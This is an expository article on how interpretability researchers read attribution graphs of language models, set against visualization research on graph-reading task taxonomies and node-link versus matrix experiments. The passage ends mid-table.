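# Graph-Reading Tasks and What Interpretability Researchers Ask of Attribution Graphs

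## Node-link diagrams and attribution graphs

In mathematics, a graph is a set of objects together with the connections between pairs of them. Rail networks, family trees and food webs all have this form, and most people see them as drawings, with dots or boxes for the objects and lines for the connections. Someone reading a rail map might want to know which stations are next to a given one, whether a train can get from one station to another, or where the network would break if a station closed. Researchers who study such drawings sort these uses into kinds of task so they can test which drawing suits which task.

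Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs, also read graphs. An attribution graph shows the steps by which a language model produced one output on one prompt, and it can have hundreds of nodes. Much like the rail traveller, researchers ask what leads into a node, what lies downstream of it, and where two routes join.

### Nodes, links and two ways to show them

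The objects in a graph are its nodes, and the connections between them are its links. Links are also called edges, which is the more common term in the literature on attribution graphs. A directed link runs from a source node to a target node, and a weighted link has a number assigned to it. A path is a chain of links from one node to another.

Suppose tank A feeds water to tanks B and C at 3 litres and 1 litre a minute, and these feed tank D at 2 litres and 1 litre. That is a graph with four nodes and four directed, weighted links. A node-link diagram draws the nodes as marks and the links as lines between them:

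```
       3         2
  A ------> B ------> D
  |                   ^
  +-------> C --------+
       1         1
```

Two paths lead from A to D, one through B and one through C. No path leads from B to C. The graph is acyclic because no path leads from any tank back to itself.

An adjacency matrix holds the same information as a table with one row and one column per node, in which a filled cell marks a link:

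| Target ↓ / Source → | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | | | |
| B | 3 | | | |
| C | 1 | | | |
| D | | 2 | 1 | |

Textbooks differ on whether sources go in the rows or the columns. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) puts them in the columns, so row D lists everything that feeds D and column A lists everything that A feeds. The matrix has a cell for every possible pair of nodes, which makes 16 cells for these four links and 90,000 for a graph of 300 nodes. Following a path in the matrix takes several look-ups, from row D to the filled cell in column B, then to row B, and so on. In the drawing, a reader can follow the lines by eye if there are not too many.

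### What an attribution graph contains

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It does this through a stack of layers. Each layer typically has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part, whose neurons process the information at each position. Neurons make poor nodes for a readable graph because each one typically responds to many unrelated things.

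Ameisen and colleagues, a team at the AI company Anthropic, therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for the MLPs. It approximates the MLPs' output using features, units of which only a few are active at any moment and which often correspond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or the idea of a sport. With their largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. So for each prompt they add back whatever the transcoder missed, and they hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors (numbers by which the model rescales its internal signals) at their values from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but it may use a different mechanism. They therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses,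 which they check by intervention, changing a feature's activity inside the real model to see what else changes.

The graph has four types of node. A token node represents a token of the prompt. A feature node represents one feature active at one token position, so a feature active at two positions gives two nodes. An error node represents a part of the computation that the features do not capture, and it cannot be interpreted. A logit node represents a candidate output token, and the logit is the score that the model turns into a probability. The library described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) includes the ten most likely candidates, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. Edges start at token, feature and error nodes and end at feature and logit nodes.

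Each edge has a weight, the direct linear effect of its source on its target. For a source feature s and a target t, Ameisen and colleagues define it as

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source, meaning how strongly it is active on this prompt, and w(s→t) is the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of that activation. The second factor gathers all the direct routes between the two nodes, both within a token position and across positions by way of attention. A route that runs through another feature does not count towards it, because that is a path of two edges. Token and error nodes have no activation to multiply, so their edges are simply the effect of the node as it stands.

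These weights have a convenient property: the input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges. In an ordinary network nothing so simple holds, because MLP neurons, attention and normalisation all respond to their inputs in nonlinear ways, and one input can change what another does. Here the features bridge over the MLPs, and the other two nonlinearities are constants for the prompt in question. Only multiplication by fixed numbers and addition remain between one feature and the next, so each source makes its own separate contribution. (The formula for the sum in *Circuit Tracing* has w where A belongs, though the text around it correctly speaks of incoming edges.)

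Suppose a feature for Texas has an activation of 8 and a weight of 1.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". The edge between them is 8 × 1.5 = 12. If a second feature contributes another 12, a token 3 and an error node 3, the Austin feature's input is 30, and the feature becomes active if 30 exceeds its threshold. The earlier *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) has a similar rule, in which a node's attribution equals the sum of its incoming edges, but it assumes that the transcoders make no error. Error nodes remove the need for that assumption, but they add inputs that readers cannot interpret.

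Holding attention fixed also limits the graph, which shows that information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph for the answer "B" leads back to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model picked out 1945.

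### Size before and after pruning

The transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their research model have around a hundred active features at each token position. Most pairs of nodes have some effect on each other, so the graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Before anyone reads the graph, the researchers prune it by ranking nodes by influence, which is a node's total effect on the output over all direct and indirect paths. They keep the top-ranked nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold, but it often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

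The same default thresholds gave graphs of similar size when *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the method to FLUX.1, an image-generation model. The raw graphs for image outputs averaged 1.8 million edges. Merging positions reduced this to about 274,000, and pruning reduced it further to 20,713 edges across 337 nodes. That is roughly sixty edges per node, far more than a drawing can show at once.

The choice of node threshold considerably affects what a reader sees. For a prompt with a made-up acronym, Ameisen and colleagues got 236 nodes at a threshold of 0.95, 137 at 0.9, 55 at the default of 0.8 and 27 at 0.7. Over the same range, their completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the remaining graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.58. The same threshold can also produce graphs of different sizes in different setups. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*,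 Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) worked with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They also used a different kind of transcoder, with a separate one for each layer. Their denser graphs had about 585 features at 0.7, and they had to lower the threshold to 0.4 to get graphs of 40 to 80 features.

Even before pruning, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) restricts the computation to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes because larger graphs fit poorly in memory.

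### What the interface shows

Ameisen and colleagues built an interactive viewer for these graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version on the website Neuronpedia, where anyone can enter a prompt and get a graph. Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by June 2025, according to Lin's *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (2025).

The version in circuit-tracer has four panes. The first is a node-link diagram of the whole pruned graph. It places nodes by token from left to right and by layer from bottom to top, with the prompt's tokens along the bottom and the candidate outputs at the top. The reader can adjust how much of the graph to filter out. When the reader clicks on a node, the second pane lists the nodes that contribute most to it and the nodes it contributes most to. The lists correspond to the largest entries in one row and one column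 of the adjacency matrix. The reader can follow a path by eye in the first pane or by clicking from list to list in the second.

The third pane helps the reader interpret the selected feature. It shows the passages of text on which the feature is most active and the output tokens it most promotes and suppresses, and the reader can type in a label. The fourth pane is a workspace where the nodes that the reader pins in the main graph appear as a smaller graph with labels and weighted edges. The reader can merge features that play the same part into a supernode, which then counts as a single step. Patel and colleagues say that fully annotating one graph by hand takes one to two hours.

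Since its release, the viewer has added attention features, drawn as triangles, to graphs for the model Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. Selecting one shows the features that led the model to attend from one position to another, which partly fills the gap left by treating attention patterns as fixed.

### The Dallas example

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, as a person would, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised the completion from a similar sentence.

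They found both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the graph, features for Dallas feed features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" feed others that promote the name of a capital, and both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from Dallas that skips Texas. To test the two-step route, they suppressed the Texas features in the model and switched on California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. The output changed to "Sacramento". Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, report the same combination of a Texas step and a direct shortcut in Gemma-2-2B, using a slightly different wording of the prompt.

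A cut-down version of the published graph makes a convenient worked example. Its structure simplifies the one that Lindsey and colleagues found, and its numbers are fictitious. Each number is the share of the target's input that comes from the source at the head of the column:

| Target ↓ / Source → | "Dallas" | "state" | "capital" | Texas | Say a capital | Say Austin | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
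| Texas | 0.7 | 0.2 | | | | | 0.1 |
| Say a capital | | 0.2 | 0.6 | | | | 0.2 |
| Say Austin | 0.1 | | | 0.4 | 0.4 | | 0.1 |
| Austin logit | | | | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | |

The three names in quotation marks are tokens of the prompt. "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin" are features, though each is a group of features in the published graph. "Say" is the usual label for a feature that promotes a particular output. The error column stands for three error nodes, one for each feature. The graph here has ten nodes and thirteen edges. The published graph also has features that detect the words "Dallas" and "capital", which the token nodes replace here.

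Shares are calculated from raw edge weights by dropping any minus signs and dividing each incoming edge by the total, as Ameisen and colleagues do, so that every row adds up to 1. The raw weights of 12, 12, 3 and 3 in the earlier illustration become the 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 of the "say Austin" row. Shares make rows easy to compare, but they hide whether a source pushes its target up or down. For example, when Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they found that basketball features had positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative ones to "football". In the Dallas example, all the raw weights are positive.

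The shortcut is the 0.1 that "say Austin" receives directly from "Dallas". The logit's row has a second shortcut, since Texas supplies 0.2 of the logit's input without going through "say Austin".

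## The taxonomies of graph-reading tasks

To spot the shortcut in the Dallas example, a reader lists everything that feeds "say Austin" and notices "Dallas" as well as "Texas". Many questions about graphs can be broken into small steps like these. In *Task Taxonomy for Graph Visualization*, Lee, Plaisant and colleagues (2006) set out to list the questions people commonly ask of graphs and break each into its steps. Much of the later work on the subject builds on their list.

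At the time, few researchers had tested graph-drawing systems on real users, and their tasks were each specific to one field, so the results were hard to generalise. Lee and colleagues wanted a common list of tasks that designers could use to improve a system and evaluators could use to compare several. They started with tree-reading tasks from a 2003 visualization contest, wrote down questions about food webs, bibliographies and student class assignments, and added tasks from published user studies. They then compared the result with ten low-level tasks that Amar, Eagan and Stasko had extracted in 2005 from questions about tables of data. Almost every graph question was a combination of those ten, applied to nodes or links instead of table rows. Where a question didn't fit, they added a new object or a new low-level task.

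### Objects and steps

The objects are nodes, links, paths, whole graphs, connected components, clusters and groups. A node's degree is the number of links that touch it, and a directed graph has separate counts for incoming and outgoing links. An articulation point is a node whose removal disconnects the graph, and a bridge is a link whose removal does the same. A connected component is a part of the graph whose nodes are all joined by paths and have no links to the rest. A cluster is a set of nodes with many links among themselves, while a group is any set of nodes that share an attribute or that interest the reader. On an airline map, a dozen airports with flights between nearly every pair form a cluster, and the airports of Greece form a group whether or not any flights connect them.

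The shortest path is the one whose link weights add up to the least, or the one with the fewest links if the links have no weights. This definition suits flight times but not a food web in which each weight is a food's share of the eater's diet, because there the path with the smallest total is a chain of foods that each make up little of the eater's diet.

The table lists the thirteen low-level tasks, with example questions about an airline map. Lee and colleagues added the last three.

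| Low-level task | What the reader does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve value | Looks up an attribute of a given item | How many passengers does Athens handle? |
| Filter | Finds the items that meet a condition | Which flights take under two hours? |
| Compute derived value | Works out one number for a set, such as a count or an average | How many routes leave Seoul? |
| Find extremum | Finds the item with the highest or lowest value | Which airport has the most routes? |
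| Sort | Ranks items | What is the order of airports by size? |
| Determine range | Finds the span of the values | How long are the shortest and longest flights? |
| Characterize distribution | Describes how the values are spread | Are most flights short, with a few long ones? |
| Find anomalies | Finds items that break an expected pattern | Does any small airport have unusually many routes? |
| Cluster | Finds items with similar values | Which airports have similar traffic? |
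| Correlate | Relates two attributes to each other | Do larger airports have longer routes? |
| Find adjacent nodes | Finds the nodes linked to a given node | Where can one fly direct from Seoul? |
| Scan | Runs quickly over many items | Does any city's name begin with Z? |
| Set operation | Combines sets of nodes, for instance by taking their overlap | Which cities are on both of two lists? |

Scanning differs from retrieving values because the reader doesn't have to take in each item. Someone looking for Robin Williams in a social network can skip every name that doesn't begin with R and stop once the name turns up. Of the three additions, only finding adjacent nodes is specific to graphs, and on this account it is the only basic task that doesn't also apply to spreadsheets.

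Clustering, correlating and finding anomalies are harder to evaluate in experiments because they lack ground-truth answers that an evaluator can easily compare with participants' responses.

### Questions about structure

Lee and colleagues sort the compound tasks into four groups. One group, topology-based tasks, concerns which nodes are connected to which and includes four types: adjacency, accessibility, common connection and connectivity.

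In an adjacency task, the reader finds the nodes directly linked to a given node, counts them, or finds the node that has the most of them. In the taxonomy's food-web example, the task is to count the kinds of organism that golden eagles eat. The reader finds the eagle, finds its adjacent nodes, filters the links and counts what remains. The filter presumably handles direction, since a neighbour of the eagle might be something that eats eagles. Finding the most popular person in a network of friends is a single step, "find extremum", because the taxonomy treats degree, the number of links a node has, as an attribute of the node. That description is fair if the software prints the degree beside each name, but in a plain drawing the reader has to estimate it for one node after another.

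An accessibility task asks for the nodes that can be reached from a given node, directly or indirectly. Lee and colleagues treat it as a repeated adjacency task, because each further step applies the same look-up to the nodes found in the previous one. In the water-tank example, the reader starts from tank A and finds B and C, then looks from B and C and finds D, and stops when the next round adds nothing new. A limit on the distance fixes the number of rounds. To find the cities that a traveller can reach from Seoul by changing planes only once, the reader finds the adjacent airports, filters the links and reads off the names, then repeats these steps from each of those airports.

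The decomposition makes accessibility look like a longer version of adjacency because it omits some of the work. The reader has to remember which nodes have already come up, or the stopping rule fails. A reader who misses a link in the first round also misses any nodes beyond it that no other route reaches.

In a common-connection task, the reader looks for the nodes connected to all of several given nodes. To find everyone who knows both John and Jack, for example, the reader lists each person's friends and takes the overlap. "Connected" in the definition could include indirect connections, but the decomposition uses only one round of adjacency for each person. To find indirect connections, the reader would have to complete an accessibility task for each starting node and take the overlap of the results.

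Connectivity, the most varied of the four types, includes finding the shortest path between two nodes and identifying clusters, connected components, bridges and articulation points. Finding the shortest path from Seoul to Athens is an accessibility task with a set destination. The reader searches breadth-first, checking all the airports one flight away before any that are two flights away, and so on until Athens appears.

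Lee and colleagues describe each of the other connectivity tasks in a single step. To find the feeding link whose removal would split a food web in two, for example, the reader scans the graph for a bridge. That step doesn't explain how to find one. The reader could remove each link in turn and check whether every node can still be reached from every other, ignoring direction. Removing each node in turn finds articulation points in the same way. In the tank example, removing any one tank leaves the other three connected, so there are none. Lee and colleagues claim that all complex tasks can be seen as series of low-level ones. They show how for adjacency, accessibility and common connection, but for clusters, components, bridges and articulation points the only step they give is to scan for the answer.

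### Attributes, browsing and overview

Attribute-based tasks use the properties of nodes and links. Readers might look for nodes with a particular value or review a set of node names. They might also follow only links of a certain type or look for the link with the largest value. Suppose each link in a food web shows what percentage of the eater's diet that food makes up. To find the American crow's main food, a reader finds the crow, finds its adjacent nodes, picks the link with the highest percentage, and reads the name at the other end.

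In browsing tasks, the reader follows a given path and returns to a node visited earlier. A reader might trace energy from grass to a rabbit, to a carnivore that eats the rabbit, and to another carnivore that eats the first, then go back to the rabbit to see what else eats it. Unlike in accessibility tasks, the reader knows the route in advance.

In an overview task, the reader makes a quick estimate, such as the rough size of a social network or whether it has obvious clusters. Lee and colleagues note that an estimate is sometimes more useful than an exact answer, and that a suitable layout makes some topology tasks easy to do from an overview. Counting clusters can therefore be either an overview task or a topology task, depending on how exact the answer has to be.

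They set four kinds of question apart as high-level tasks, outside the four groups:

- comparing two or more graphs, for example to see what several food webs have in common or where they conflict
- recognising that two nodes stand for the same thing, as when an author appears twice in a co-authorship graph
- interpreting, such as giving a group a meaningful name or choosing a representative for a cluster
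- working out how a graph has changed over time

The third will be familiar from attribution graphs, where naming a supernode is a routine part of the work.

The list of thirteen leaves out finding the starting node, though most of the decompositions begin with it. Lee and colleagues say that evaluators may want to exclude this step, since software with a search box does it for the user. An earlier list gives it more weight. *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, 2004) described a taxonomy of generic graph tasks and tested seven of them. According to the slides of Fekete (2014), who co-wrote both lists, the seven included finding a node by name, the most connected node, a link between two nodes, a common neighbour and a path, and matrices generally did better on graphs of more than twenty nodes, except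 on the path task. Lee and colleagues' general adjacency questions don't include checking for a link between two named nodes, though this is one of the simplest questions about a graph.

### Purpose and method

In *A Multi-Level Typology of Abstract Visualization Tasks*, Brehmer and Munzner (2013) made the broader criticism that task lists of this kind mix up ends and means. Terms like "filter" and "derive" don't distinguish the two. For example, someone may derive a new number because they want the number itself or because they need it to test a hypothesis.

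Their example is a person with a large tree diagram who wants to show colleagues the path between two nodes. The 2006 taxonomy classifies this as a topology task, specifically connectivity and the shortest path. This classification identifies what the person is interested in but omits that the purpose is to present something, and it is the same whichever software the person uses.

Brehmer and Munzner describe a task by answering three questions, the first of which is why someone does it. At the top level, people either consume information (to present it, discover something or enjoy it) or produce something new. The next level is the type of search, which depends on what the person already knows. People look up a target when they know what it is and where it is, locate it when they know only what it is, browse when they know where to look but not exactly what for, and explore when they know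 neither. At the lowest level, once they have found the targets, they identify one, compare several or summarise them all.

The "how" of a task is the set of methods the person uses, such as selecting, filtering, rearranging or annotating. The "what" is the task's input and output, and the output of one task can be the input of the next. In the tree example, the person's purpose is to present, locate and identify a path, regardless of the software. The methods depend on the tool. In SpaceTree they include filtering and aggregating the unselected parts of the tree, while in TreeJuxtaposer they include rearranging the tree to keep the relevant areas visible.

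The 2006 terms fall into different parts of this scheme. The two browsing tasks are following a path and revisiting a node, but Brehmer and Munzner put following a path under "why", as browsing, and revisiting a node under "how", as navigating. Scanning belongs with summarising, under "why", while giving a group a meaningful name is annotation, under "how". They call their scheme a typology because, in their usage, a taxonomy classifies observable events and a typology classifies abstract concepts. They mean it to complement specialised lists, such as the one for graphs, rather than replace them.

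### Groups, change and causes

Other researchers extended the list because their graphs had features that it didn't cover. *Group-Level Graph Visualization Taxonomy* (Saket, Simonetto and Kobourov, 2014) covers diagrams that colour or outline sets of nodes. The researchers drew up 29 tasks by studying how people use such diagrams and interviewing experts, then sorted the tasks by the information needed to answer them. Some need only the groups, such as finding the neighbours of a group. Others also need the nodes (which group contains a given node?), the links (which group has the most links?) or both (which group contains the node with the highest degree?).

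Many group-level tasks are familiar graph tasks applied to a metagraph, a smaller graph in which each group becomes a node and two groups are linked if any of their members are. In an example from Saket and colleagues, a courier company's parcels travel from the United States to India through the United Kingdom and Italy. In the metagraph, parcels from North America to Asia go through Europe. However, a path in the metagraph may not exist in the underlying graph. If the company had no connection between the United Kingdom and Italy, the metagraph would still show a route through Europe, but no parcel could take it. A few tasks, such as finding the group with the largest area or the longest boundary with another group, are about the drawing and have no equivalent in the underlying graph.

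In *A Task Taxonomy for Network Evolution Analysis*, Ahn, Plaisant and Shneiderman addressed how graphs change, one of the questions left over in 2006. They surveyed 44 systems for displaying changing networks and refined their taxonomy with feedback from nine network analysts. Each task combines an entity (a node or link, a group, or the whole network), a property of that entity, and a temporal feature such as growth, stability or a sudden peak.

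The extension closest to attribution graphs comes from biology. A biological pathway is a diagram of how genes, proteins and other molecules act on one another, so like an attribution graph it is directed and represents causes. *A taxonomy of visualization tasks for the analysis of biological pathway data* (Murray, McGee and Forbes, 2017) draws on open-ended interviews with seven researchers, from a master's student to a distinguished professor, and sorts their tasks into three categories. Attribute tasks include comparing pathways and checking which studies support a link and how strong the evidence is. Relationship tasks include finding the products of a reaction, everything downstream of a gene, and feedback loops. Modification tasks are annotating and correcting the data.

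Finding everything downstream of a gene starts with an accessibility task in a directed graph. Murray and colleagues point out that a biologist also wants to know what a change in one gene does to the others, while the 2006 attribute tasks deal only with static values. Suppose gene A raises the activity of genes B and C, B raises that of D, and C lowers it. D is accessible from A, but whether D becomes more or less active when a drug boosts A depends on the strength of all four links. Lee and colleagues allow for computing with link attributes, but none of their examples works out the combined effect of several routes. The same problem arises with the signed edge weights of an attribution graph, although feedback loops don't arise there because the graph is acyclic.

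Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their list isn't exhaustive and that they didn't use a structured interview method. Their sample of seven people is also small, though it includes several kinds of biologist. Their attention to evidence is still a real addition to the general taxonomy, in which links are taken as given and the reader only has to find them.

### Tasks that don't need names

*Visualization Tasks for Unlabeled Graphs* (Oddo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks for graphs whose nodes have no lasting names, so only the pattern of connections matters. Four nodes can form 38 different connected graphs if each node has a name, but only six if the nodes are interchangeable. Some kinds of plot look identical for any two graphs with the same structure, and researchers had no agreed set of tasks for testing these plots.

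Each task in this scheme combines a target, an action and a scope. The target is a structure, such as a bridge, a cycle or the whole graph. The six actions are group, categorize, quantify, compare, classify and locate. The scope runs from single nodes and links, through subgraphs and whole graphs, to pairs and larger collections of graphs. Asking where the bridges are combines the target "bridge" with the action "locate" at the smallest scope. Harder questions chain several tasks together. To see whether the largest clique (a set of nodes all linked to one another) lies near the edge of the graph, the reader must find the cliques, measure them and then locate the largest.

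Oddo and colleagues observe that most of the 2006 topology tasks start from given nodes, so they can't be done without node names. Of the thirteen general questions under the four topology types, eight need at least one named node. The other five involve finding clusters, connected components, bridges, articulation points and the node with the most neighbours. This division differs from the original four types and separates finding the shortest path from the other connectivity tasks.

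Direction is a problem for the scheme. Oddo and colleagues hold that a directed graph needs labels, so an unlabeled graph can't be directed. Yet they translate the biologists' feedback loop into their terms as a cycle. A feedback loop must lead back to its start when one follows the direction of its edges, and the translation drops that requirement. If one ignores direction, the four water tanks form a cycle, from A to B to D to C and back to A, although no water ever returns to A.

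### One name for different tasks

The categories have also shifted among authors who took them directly from the 2006 paper. Bae, Cave and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Network Science and Vision Science*, who match tasks with the perceptual mechanisms behind them, say that they build on it. Their summary table nevertheless files several tasks elsewhere:

| Task | Lee and colleagues | Bae and colleagues |
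|---|---|---|
| Nodes linked to a given node | Adjacency | Direct connection |
| Nodes linked to all of several given nodes | Common connection | Not listed |
| Shortest path, clusters, components, bridges | Connectivity | Common connection |
| Articulation points | Connectivity | End points |
| Comparing graphs | High-level, outside the four groups | Overview |

The second and third rows matter most, because someone who reads that a drawing helps with "common connection" would take that to mean comparing lists of neighbours under one scheme, and tracing paths or spotting clusters under the other. Bae and colleagues don't explain the change. In their prose, they also class estimating the size of a network as a topology-based task, while Lee and colleagues put it under overview.

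Task definitions can differ even when the headings stay the same. *GuidelineExplorer* (Guckes, Eisenhardt and colleagues, 2024) keeps all four topology types but defines common connection as finding a set of nodes that are connected to each other. By that definition, John and Jack's mutual friends would have to know one another, which the original task did not require. Ahn and colleagues list "attribute" as a fifth topology-based task and also have a separate attribute-based group.

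Taxonomies can group the same task differently without casting doubt on the task itself. Shortest paths can go with accessibility, because both involve following links one by one, or with clusters, because both concern the shape of the graph, and the choice is a matter of convenience. A category name is therefore a poor guide to what an experiment measured, and the instruction given to participants is a better one.

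### What designers and evaluators can use

A taxonomy is most useful as a checklist. Lee and colleagues show this by marking which objects and tasks several graph tools focus on. In their assessment, a tree-style browser called TreePlus concentrates on nodes and doesn't deal with clusters, while most matrices and ordinary node-link diagrams do well at clusters. They warn that their table is an illustration and not fully accurate. A designer can use the same method to notice, for example, that users of a new tool can't find a common neighbour without clicking through two lists. Evaluators can use a taxonomy to check that a study includes more than one kind of task, which Saket and colleagues give as a reason for having categories.

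Which taxonomy to use depends on the kind of study. A task such as "find the nodes linked to both of these" can go almost unchanged into the instructions for a timed test. Brehmer and Munzner concede that their typology isn't specific enough for such experiments, and they claim to have directly validated only its power to describe. They recommend it for observing and interviewing people at work, where the purpose of a task is part of what the researcher wants to learn. Saket and colleagues found that they could fill in the typology's three answers only for examples, because a full description depends on details that only a study's designer knows, such as whether participants already know where a node is.

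Evaluators also need to know whether an answer is right, but tasks in the same category can differ in whether they have one correct answer. Among connectivity tasks, the length of the shortest path between two airports has one correct value, but the number of clusters usually doesn't. Lee and colleagues define a cluster by "high connectivity" and set no threshold, so two careful readers can count differently without either making a mistake. The categories also don't show which tasks matter most. Lee and colleagues list tasks they believe to be common, but they don't count how often analysts do each.

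It is hard to get advice from a taxonomy on how to draw a particular graph, because the right design depends on more than the task. Guckes and colleagues, who sort design guidelines by task among other things, give an example. Holten and van Wijk found that tapered lines, thick at one end and thin at the other, show the direction of a link better than arrowheads. Tapered lines failed when von Landesberger and colleagues tried them on a map of people's movements, because the places had fixed positions and the lines overlapped. Readers had the same task in both cases, but Holten and van Wijk's graphs were sparser and their nodes could go anywhere on the page.

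Bae and colleagues limit their framework to unweighted and undirected networks of 21 to 50 nodes, with at most two links per node. The pruned graphs in *DifFRACT* are directed and weighted, and have about 60 nodes.

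## How the difficulty of reading changes with the task

How hard a question is to answer depends on how the graph is drawn as well as on the type of question. To measure this, researchers draw the same graph in several ways, ask the same questions about each drawing, and record how often people answer incorrectly and how long they take. Most of these experiments compare node-link diagrams with adjacency matrices, and which works better often depends on the question.

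### Seven tasks on random graphs

Much of this work builds on a 2004 experiment by Ghoniem and colleagues. They generated random graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes with densities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, where 0 means no links and 1 means every possible link. They drew the graphs as node-link diagrams and as matrices, and participants could select and highlight nodes. Participants did the five search tasks listed in the previous section, from finding a node by name to finding a path, and also estimated the numbers of nodes and links.

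Matrices generally outperformed node-link diagrams on graphs of more than 20 nodes, except in path finding, where node-link diagrams consistently did better. Fekete (2014), in *Matrix-Based Visualization of Graphs*, adds that node-link diagrams are preferable for graphs that are both small and sparse.

This result is plausible because of how the two drawings use space. In a matrix, no link can hide another, and checking for a link takes one look-up whether the graph has 50 links or 5,000. In a node-link diagram of a dense graph, lines cross each other and run over nodes they don't connect. But the node-link diagram is better for following a path, because a reader can trace a line to the next node without reading any names. In a matrix, the reader has to remember a name from one look-up to the next.

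Keller, Eckert and Clarkson (2006) found the same pattern as the earlier comparisons outside random graphs. In *Matrices or node link diagrams*, they ran several experiments on product models from engineering, with graphs of 8 to 50 nodes.

### Fourteen tasks on two real networks

Random graphs lack the clusters and highly connected hubs of many real networks. Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov (2017), in *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations*, therefore used a network of 258 cooking ingredients, with 1,090 links joining ingredients that recipes often combine. They recruited 557 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant used only one kind of drawing and did two or three of the fourteen tasks. In *Node-link or Adjacency Matrices*, the same researchers added a second experiment with 307 more people and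 a network of 332 US airports with 2,126 flight connections.

These networks are larger than the random graphs of 2004 but much sparser, with 4.2 and 6.4 links per node, or 3% to 4% of all possible links. The researchers also ordered the matrix's rows and columns to bring clusters together, whereas the 2004 matrices were alphabetical. Participants could zoom, pan and highlight nodes in both drawings.

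The table shows the eight tasks about links and paths, with the drawing that gave better results over the two experiments.

| Task | Type | Time limit | Better drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two nodes has more links? | Adjacency | 15 s | Node-link |
| Select all the neighbours of a node | Adjacency | 25 s | Node-link, in the 2017 summary only |
| Is this node linked to the one named? | Adjacency | 20 s | Node-link |
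| Select all the common neighbours of two nodes | Common connection | 30 s | Matrix |
| Which of three named nodes is linked to both of these? | Common connection | 60 s | Matrix |
| How many nodes are within two links of this one? | Accessibility | 60 s | Node-link |
| How long is the shortest path between two nodes? | Connectivity | 60 s | Node-link |
| Which of two pairs of nodes is closer together? | Overview | 10 s | Node-link |

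The other six tasks concerned clusters, groups and memory. People did slightly better with matrices on the cluster and group tasks, and those who had used the node-link diagram better remembered their earlier answers.

The adjacency results go against the 2004 experiment, in which matrices generally did better on questions about single links and highly connected nodes. Okoe and colleagues had expected no difference on these tasks. They suggest that sparse graphs waste space in a matrix, because an empty matrix is as large as a full one. When participants zoomed out to see a node's whole row, they could barely read the labels, and when they zoomed in, they had to move back and forth between the cell and its labels. When selecting neighbours, matrix users scored 0.79 in 22 seconds for a node near the top of the matrix, where the column labels were, and 0.5 in 27 seconds for one near the bottom.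 This comparison covers only two nodes, which may have differed in other ways, but it fits the explanation.

Two nodes' common neighbours are easier to find in a matrix than in a diagram because the nodes' rows have the same columns. The reader highlights both rows and scans along them for a column that is filled in both. In a diagram, the reader has to follow every line from one node and remember where each ends while following the lines from the other.

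The accuracy scores allow a fair comparison of two drawings on the same task, but they can't show that one task is harder than another, because the two kinds of task are scored differently. For tasks where participants selected nodes, the score is the fraction of all the correct nodes that they selected, with no penalty for wrong ones. Someone who finds six of eight neighbours and adds five wrong nodes scores 0.75. For numerical answers, the score falls as the relative error grows, so an answer of 3 for a path of length 4 also scores 0.75.

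Completion times can also be misleading. In the ingredients experiment, matrix users were significantly faster on the shortest-path task, but only because many gave up. One wrote that they hadn't known how to count the links and had guessed. In the airports experiment, matrix users were slower.

Ghoniem and colleagues report that node-link diagrams were better for path finding throughout their 2004 evaluation. Okoe and colleagues also overstate that study's result when they say that matrices did better on all tasks for large, dense graphs.

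### Four drawings of directed graphs

None of these graphs had directed links, so readers didn't have to work out which way each link ran. *Compared drawing styles for directed graphs* (2014) describes an experiment in which 21 student volunteers read four directed graphs of 77 to 122 nodes, with 2.5 to 3.5 links per node. Some of the graphs had cycles. The students saw each graph in four styles:

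- a hierarchical drawing, in which links flow in a common direction as far as possible
- an orthogonal drawing, in which links consist of horizontal and vertical segments and can run in any direction
- an overloaded orthogonal drawing, which also uses horizontal and vertical segments but draws every link of an acyclic graph upwards and to the right with one bend, and lets segments overlap
- an adjacency matrix.

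The table gives the error rate for each of four tasks, with the mean response time in brackets. In PA, participants decide whether there is a path between two highlighted nodes. In DE, they find a node's out-degree, the number of links that leave it. In CA, they decide whether two nodes have a common neighbour, and in CY, whether a node is part of a cycle. The source gives no unit for the times, which are presumably in seconds.

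| Drawing | Path (PA) | Out-degree (DE) | Common neighbour (CA) | Cycle (CY) |
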